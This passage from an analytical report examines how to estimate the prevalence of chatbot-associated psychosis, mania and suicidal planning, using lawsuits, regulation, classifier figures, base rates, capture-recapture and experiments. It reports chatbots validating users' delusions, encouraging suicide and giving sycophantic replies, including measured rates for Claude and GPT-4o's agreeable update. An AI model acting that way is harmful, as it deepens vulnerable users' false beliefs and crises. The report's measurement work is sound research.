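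Attorneys general can also sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, and their examples include encouraging suicide and delusions. Their suits may produce better evidence on prevalence than a suit over one death, because a state trying to show that a company misled the public has a strong reason to request any internal rates the company measured across all its users.

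Companies can resist regulators as well as plaintiffs. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information after the Tumbler Ridge shooting and then ordered it to produce certain documents. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to someone's health that a model directly or indirectly led to. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act clarifies that this includes mental health. Developers who sign the code have ten days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health after learning that their model was involved.

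A developer often does not learn of a serious harm until a family or journalist makes contact, so the reports may mostly repeat cases that are already in the news or before a court. Most delusions that a chatbot reinforces would never meet the threshold for reporting. The act also does not require the AI Office to publish the reports. The separate rules for high-risk systems add little, since they apply to listed uses such as recruitment and to products such as some medical devices, which do not normally include general-purpose chatbots.

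The Digital Services Act comes closest to giving researchers what they need. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks that include serious harm to people's mental well-being. The company must comply unless it shows that it lacks the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets, and even then it must propose an alternative. By contrast, Anthropic's participation in its pilot with outside researchers was voluntary.

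The act covers a search engine only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has designated it. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, and at the end of that year the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. If the Commission designated only the search feature, OpenAI could argue that the act does not cover a conversation about suicidal thoughts in which ChatGPT never searched the web. Researchers would also have to show that they need the data they request and can keep it secure, and a regulator may well decide that counts or de-identified samples are enough.

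## Comparing and combining the sources

None of the sources so far combines a large known population, the full conversation and a confirmed outcome.

| Source | What it counts | Denominator | Transcript | Outcome | Delay | Who controls it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier monitoring | Users or messages with distress markers; sometimes harmful replies | All monitored users or messages | Yes, mostly read by a model | No | Seconds for a flag, months for a published rate | Developer | False flags and missed cases |
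| Usage analytics | Conversations with a given feature | Conversations in the sample | Yes, read only by a model | Only if the user mentions it | Weeks to months | Developer | Wording of the facet; loss of small groups |
| User and family reports | People who say a chatbot harmed them or a relative | None | Sometimes, in part | Yes, rarely confirmed | Days to years | Support groups, agencies | Publicity; silence from people who still hold the delusion |
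| Donated transcripts | Messages with a given feature | The donors' messages | Yes | Partly | Months | Donors, researchers | Most donors already blame the chatbot |
| Case reports | Individual patients | None | Sometimes | Yes | Months | Clinicians | Severe and unusual cases |
| Health records | Patients whose notes mention a chatbot | All patients of one health service | Rarely | Yes | Months to years | Health services | Staff don't ask, or don't write it down |
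| Clinician surveys | Clinicians who have seen such patients | Clinicians who replied | No | Second-hand | Months | Professional bodies | Low response; two clinicians reporting one patient |
| Courts and regulators | Alleged cases; companies' internal records | Usually none | Yes | Yes | Often years | Judges, lawyers, officials | Deaths with complete logs |

Delays can be long even when detection is instant. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Legal evidence takes even longer to emerge. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several US states had subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety by June 2026. The documents go to the states' lawyers, and the public may never read most of them.

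A source may have a good denominator but not the most useful one. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes each week. If the same share of ChatGPT's users did so, and everyone with signs of psychosis or mania were among them, OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of all users would be about 0.9% of those users. Someone deciding whether to confide in a chatbot would care more about the second figure.

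### Does ChatGPT harm 560,000 people a week?

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025, so OpenAI's figure of 0.07% corresponds to about 560,000 users. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on whether "AI psychosis" is a separate illness, gives this number but adds that the number cannot be used to distinguish psychosis from AI-associated delusions. Futurism's *By the Numbers* presented OpenAI's estimates less carefully, as a count of users with signs of the very crises that the chatbot was reportedly "driving".

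The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* also gives the 560,000 figure, and says that around 1.2 million users talk to ChatGPT about suicidal ideation each week. The number who mention suicidal thoughts of any kind must be higher, because OpenAI's 0.15% covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

For ChatGPT to harm 560,000 people a week, four things would have to be true.

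OpenAI's 0.07% estimate depends on the accuracy of its classifier, which is unproven. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, but doesn't say whether it corrected the 0.07% for them. If 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, half the flags are wrong, and the classifier misses no real cases, the true number of affected users is 280,000. Any missed cases would raise that number.

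OpenAI counts "possible signs" in text, and not everyone who shows these signs is ill. Some of these users will be writing fiction, describing a relative's illness or coming down from a drug. Others will be gravely ill, but a classifier cannot separate the groups by diagnosis.

For the 0.07% to measure harm, everyone who is ill would have to come to harm in the conversation, which is also false. In one example OpenAI published, a user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT replies that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down and gives the number of a crisis line. This user belongs in the 0.07%, but the reply probably helped.

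Combining two of OpenAI's figures does not give a useful estimate of how often messages showing signs of psychosis or mania get a harmful reply. The company found such signs in 0.01% of messages, or 10 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues later found that 5.2 in 100,000 replies reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about half, but rounding alone makes that result useless. A published rate of 0.01% could mean anything from 5 to 15 messages in 100,000, which puts the share of harmful replies anywhere from 35% to more than 100%. Williams and colleagues also studied a later model with a different grader, and may have counted beliefs that fell well short of an emergency.

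Finally, ChatGPT would have to be the cause. The 0.07% figure is not evidence either way, because heavy chatbot use can be an early symptom of psychosis or mania. The figure could be the same whether ChatGPT had made all of these people worse or all of them better.

The figure is also weekly, so adding up 52 weeks gives about 29 million user-weeks, not 29 million people.

In one week, roughly 560,000 users sent messages that OpenAI's systems associated with psychosis or mania. The number of people harmed could be higher, because a chatbot can also give a dangerous reply to someone who has shown no sign of a crisis.

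### Population rates by the week and by the year

Whether 0.07% is high depends on the comparison. A large meta-analysis of international studies found 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorders per 100,000 people per year, or about 0.027%. About 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder at any given time.

| Rate in the general population | As published | As a share of people | OpenAI's 0.07% by comparison |
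|---|---|---:|---|
| New psychotic disorders | 26.6 per 100,000 per year | 0.0005% in a week | About 140 times as high |
| Ongoing psychotic disorders | 1 in 250 at any time | 0.4% | About a sixth |

A headline writer could therefore claim that ChatGPT users are 140 times as likely as other people to be psychotic, or only a sixth as likely, but either claim would mislead readers. The rate of ongoing illness is the better match because OpenAI counted anyone who showed signs that week, not only people who had just become ill. But that rate includes many people whose treatment is working and who might show no signs in a chat, and it leaves out most people with mania.

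If ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, about 3.2 million of the 800 million would have had an ongoing psychotic disorder. OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is compatible with most of them using ChatGPT without showing it, but also with many people with such disorders not using ChatGPT at all and the chatbot making some healthy people ill.

At an incidence rate of 26.6 per 100,000 per year, about 4,100 of 800 million users would develop a psychotic disorder in an average week even if chatbots had no effect. Some people will therefore become psychotic while using ChatGPT regardless, and to show an effect, researchers would have to show that there were more than 4,100 cases a week.

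Figures on suicidal thoughts need the same adjustment for time. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 5% of adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and about 1.4% had made a plan. OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly figure and concerns planning or intent, so the 33-fold gap between it and the 5% does not show that ChatGPT users are less likely than other people to be suicidal.

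Suppose each person in the 1.4% was planning suicide during only one week of the year. In an average week, 0.027% of adults would be doing so. If it lasted ten weeks, the weekly figure would be 0.27%. OpenAI's 0.15% falls between the two, and would match the survey if planning lasted five or six weeks on average and everyone told ChatGPT about it every week. Nobody knows how many do tell it, so the comparison cannot show whether suicidal planning is more or less common among ChatGPT users than in the population. (The survey also covers only American adults, while ChatGPT has users of many ages and countries.)

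### Three figures near 0.07%

OpenAI's estimate, the rate of severe reality distortion potential in Claude conversations, and the figure from the Danish records study are all about 0.07%. Three independent methods appear to have found the same thing.

| | OpenAI | Sharma and colleagues | Danish records study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.07% | 0.076% | 0.07% (38 of 53,974) |
| Unit | Users active in one week | Conversations sampled over one week | Psychiatric patients over 33 months |
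| Feature | Signs of psychosis or mania in the user's messages | Replies with severe potential to distort beliefs | Notes suggesting potentially harmful chatbot use |
| A man has a delusion, and the chatbot gently corrects him | Counts | Does not count | Probably does not count |
| A healthy woman fears a rare disease, and the chatbot wrongly confirms it | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |

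The example of the woman with the imagined disease is based on an illustration from Anthropic. A conversation is rated "severe" if the user has only generic symptoms and Claude confirms their self-diagnosis without caveats. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have measured their own feature perfectly and still have no cases in common.

The units also differ, since OpenAI's figure is a share of users and the rate for Claude is a share of conversations. Suppose every ChatGPT user had ten conversations a week, and those with signs of psychosis or mania showed them in just one. OpenAI's 0.07% of users would then correspond to 0.007% of conversations, a tenth of the rate for Claude.

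Sharma and colleagues also used their rate to calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. That is 532,000 a week, and its closeness to 560,000 is another coincidence. The 100 million was an illustrative assumption, and the result is a number of conversations, not people.

The rate for Claude is easier to compare with Williams and colleagues' rate, since both concern what the chatbot wrote. Sharma and colleagues found 76 cases per 100,000 conversations, and Williams and colleagues found 5.2 per 100,000 replies. The different units could explain the gap. If one in 15 replies in the affected conversations was harmful, grading one random reply from each conversation would find about five per 100,000. The definition used for Claude was also broader, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Claude was more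 dangerous than ChatGPT. A fair comparison would need the same grader and unit for both companies' conversations.

The Danish figure matches the other two only because nobody has adjusted it for time. Thirty-eight patients in 33 months is about one every four weeks, or 0.0005% of patients per week. This conversion is crude, since one patient's harmful use may have lasted for months. The right denominator is the number of patients who used a chatbot, which nobody recorded. The Danish figure instead uses all 53,974 patients, most of whom may never have used one. Dividing by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot would give 30%.

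The Vanderbilt study in Tennessee has the same gap, although Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, took the study as a sign that the condition is uncommon. The condition may well be rare, but these records would show few cases even if it were common.

The sources are somewhat easier to compare on what the cases look like. In Morrin and colleagues' accounts from users and relatives, 102 people clearly had delusions, and the chatbot had validated the belief in 50 of those accounts (49%). At Vanderbilt, clinicians judged that the chatbot had validated the beliefs of 18 of 28 patients (64%). Both shares could be too low, because relatives and clinicians had often not read the chats. The two sources, a support group with an online form and a psychiatric hospital, also seem to reach different people. Only 5.9% of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues collected mentioned earlier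 psychosis, while 11 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients (39%) were not in their first episode.

### Estimating missed cases from two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their lists.

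Suppose that in one invented region, hospital records contain 60 people who had delusions involving a chatbot, and a support group knows of 40. Twelve people are on both lists. The hospitals therefore know of 12 of the group's 40 members, or 30%. If they know of 30% of all cases, their 60 patients imply a total of 200:

total = (people on list A × people on list B) / people on both = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

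The two lists contain 88 different people, so about 112 cases are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other, which is probably untrue of chatbot harms. A severe episode is more likely both to put someone in hospital and to make a desperate relative search for help online. Some of the lists also add cases to one another, as when the Human Line Project passes its members' chat logs to researchers, or a news story about a lawsuit brings in new members. Both effects increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. If the true total were 400, independent lists would share six people. If referrals doubled that to 12, the formula would give 200, half the true number.

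Other errors would make the estimate too high. If missing names kept researchers from matching four of the 12 people, they would find an overlap of eight and estimate 300 cases instead of 200. The same would happen if patients who had been to hospital felt less need of a support group.

A third list lets researchers estimate how strongly each pair of lists is connected. It does not help with people who have almost no chance of being on any list, such as those who still hold the delusion.

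A developer is better placed to use the method within its own records. It could compare the users its classifier flags with those who contact customer support about a crisis, matching them exactly by account. Comparing two classifiers would be less informative. If engineers built both from the same written definition, they would tend to miss the same euphemisms, and their large overlap would make recall look better than it is.

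### Experiments on replies and releases

None of these comparisons can show whether chatbots make people ill. The most direct test would be a randomized experiment. A developer could randomly give half its users a version that suggests a break after a long session and the other half a version that asks about sleep, then compare how many crises each group had. Developers already run such experiments to compare new models, but they usually measure only the replies. They also could not ethically assign anyone to a version they believed to be more dangerous.

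Suppose the better version prevented a fifth of new psychotic disorders. If users otherwise developed these disorders at the population rate, such an experiment would have to follow about 1.3 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough users, but OpenAI does not have their medical records.

Researchers can also take the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319, the control group, to do so for one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants to enforce this. The control group gave up assistants for a day so that both groups would have a similar experience of the study and be about equally likely to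 stay in it.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. Participants also met more people in person, and some wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in mood or broader well-being during the two weeks. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the study among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

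This experiment randomly assigned who gave up AI for longer, so it is much better evidence of cause than a survey. It mainly covers ordinary use, since 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. At OpenAI's rate, fewer than one person in a group of 625 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A larger version might put people at risk, because losing a chatbot can itself cause distress. Researchers would need to screen out people who depend heavily on a chatbot, but those people may be the ones most worth studying.

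Staggered releases would let researchers compare people without asking anyone to stop using a chatbot. If a developer released a new model in some regions two months before others, hospitals could check whether admissions changed first in those regions. News coverage and seasonal changes would affect all the regions, so they would be less likely to distort the result.

In a region with 10 million users, about 51 would develop a psychotic disorder in an average week, and chance alone could move this number up or down by 14. A model that raised the rate by a fifth would add only about ten cases a week, too few to distinguish from chance at first. Over ten weeks it would add about 100 cases to an expected 512, well outside the range of chance. The agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025 lasted about a week, which is too short for this kind of study. The order of release would also need to be random,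 or at least unrelated to risk. If paying customers got a model first, the comparison could be skewed because they might differ from everyone else in how much they talk to it.

### Linking chats to surveys and health records

A survey alone depends on what people remember about their chatbot use. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people without access to their chats. With users' consent, researchers can link survey answers to conversations. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues did this with chat histories from people who used chatbots for companionship, in a study described in *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*. People who chatted more often and disclosed more reported lower well-being, but this may be partly because unhappy people turn to chatbots for companionship.

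Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) is a larger example. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with their actual use of Claude. The questions covered life satisfaction, how capable people felt, how well they knew their own minds, and their relationships.

*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) found that people who used Claude.ai more were no better or worse off on any of the four measures. Well-being was more closely related to whether people used AI deliberately or out of habit. The correlation with deliberate use was 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Over the six months, only capability fell significantly, by 0.09 points on a five-point scale. Among people aged 18 to 24,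 it fell by 0.27 points.

Huxiu's detailed account, *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), reports a result that required both a survey and a classifier. In the spring, Claude gave clearly sycophantic replies in 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's. Much of the gap arose because women and men talked to Claude about different things, but some remained after Anthropic adjusted for this. By September the rates had fallen to 1% and 0.5%. People who felt more capable also received fewer sycophantic replies. This could be because sycophancy undermines people's confidence or because people who lack confidence ask for more reassurance.

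The study cannot settle which, because it had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude, and Anthropic did not assign participants to use it in different ways. Anthropic also wrote its own questions, though Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that it could easily have used validated measures (Faisal). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, although it did publish the fall in capability.

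The study is far too small to detect rare harms. If OpenAI's rates applied to Claude, one or two of the 2,192 people would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about three would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the population rate, Anthropic could expect 0.3 new cases of psychotic disorder in the whole group over six months, and only one or two even if Claude made psychosis five times as likely.

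Rare serious harms would barely change the survey averages. If 1% of participants had a breakdown and their life satisfaction fell by two points, the average would fall by only 0.02. Anthropic analyzed the heaviest 1% of users separately and did not find significantly lower well-being, but that group had only about 22 people. Also, 72% of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and anyone in a psychiatric ward in September would probably have been among them.

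Health records would show an admission even if the patient never answered another survey. A cohort study could recruit people while they were well, get their consent to link their chats to their records, and follow them for years. Researchers could then see whether long conversations, lost sleep or a new belief came first. At the population rate, though, only about eight of 10,000 people would develop a psychotic disorder over three years. Recruiting from clinics for people with early warning signs would give the study more cases. If a fifth of these patients became psychotic within two years, a study of 500 would have 100 cases, although its results might not apply to people with no earlier symptoms.

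Recruiting people early also helps researchers get consent, because a man who already thinks his neighbours have taken over his phone is unlikely to let researchers read what he types on it.
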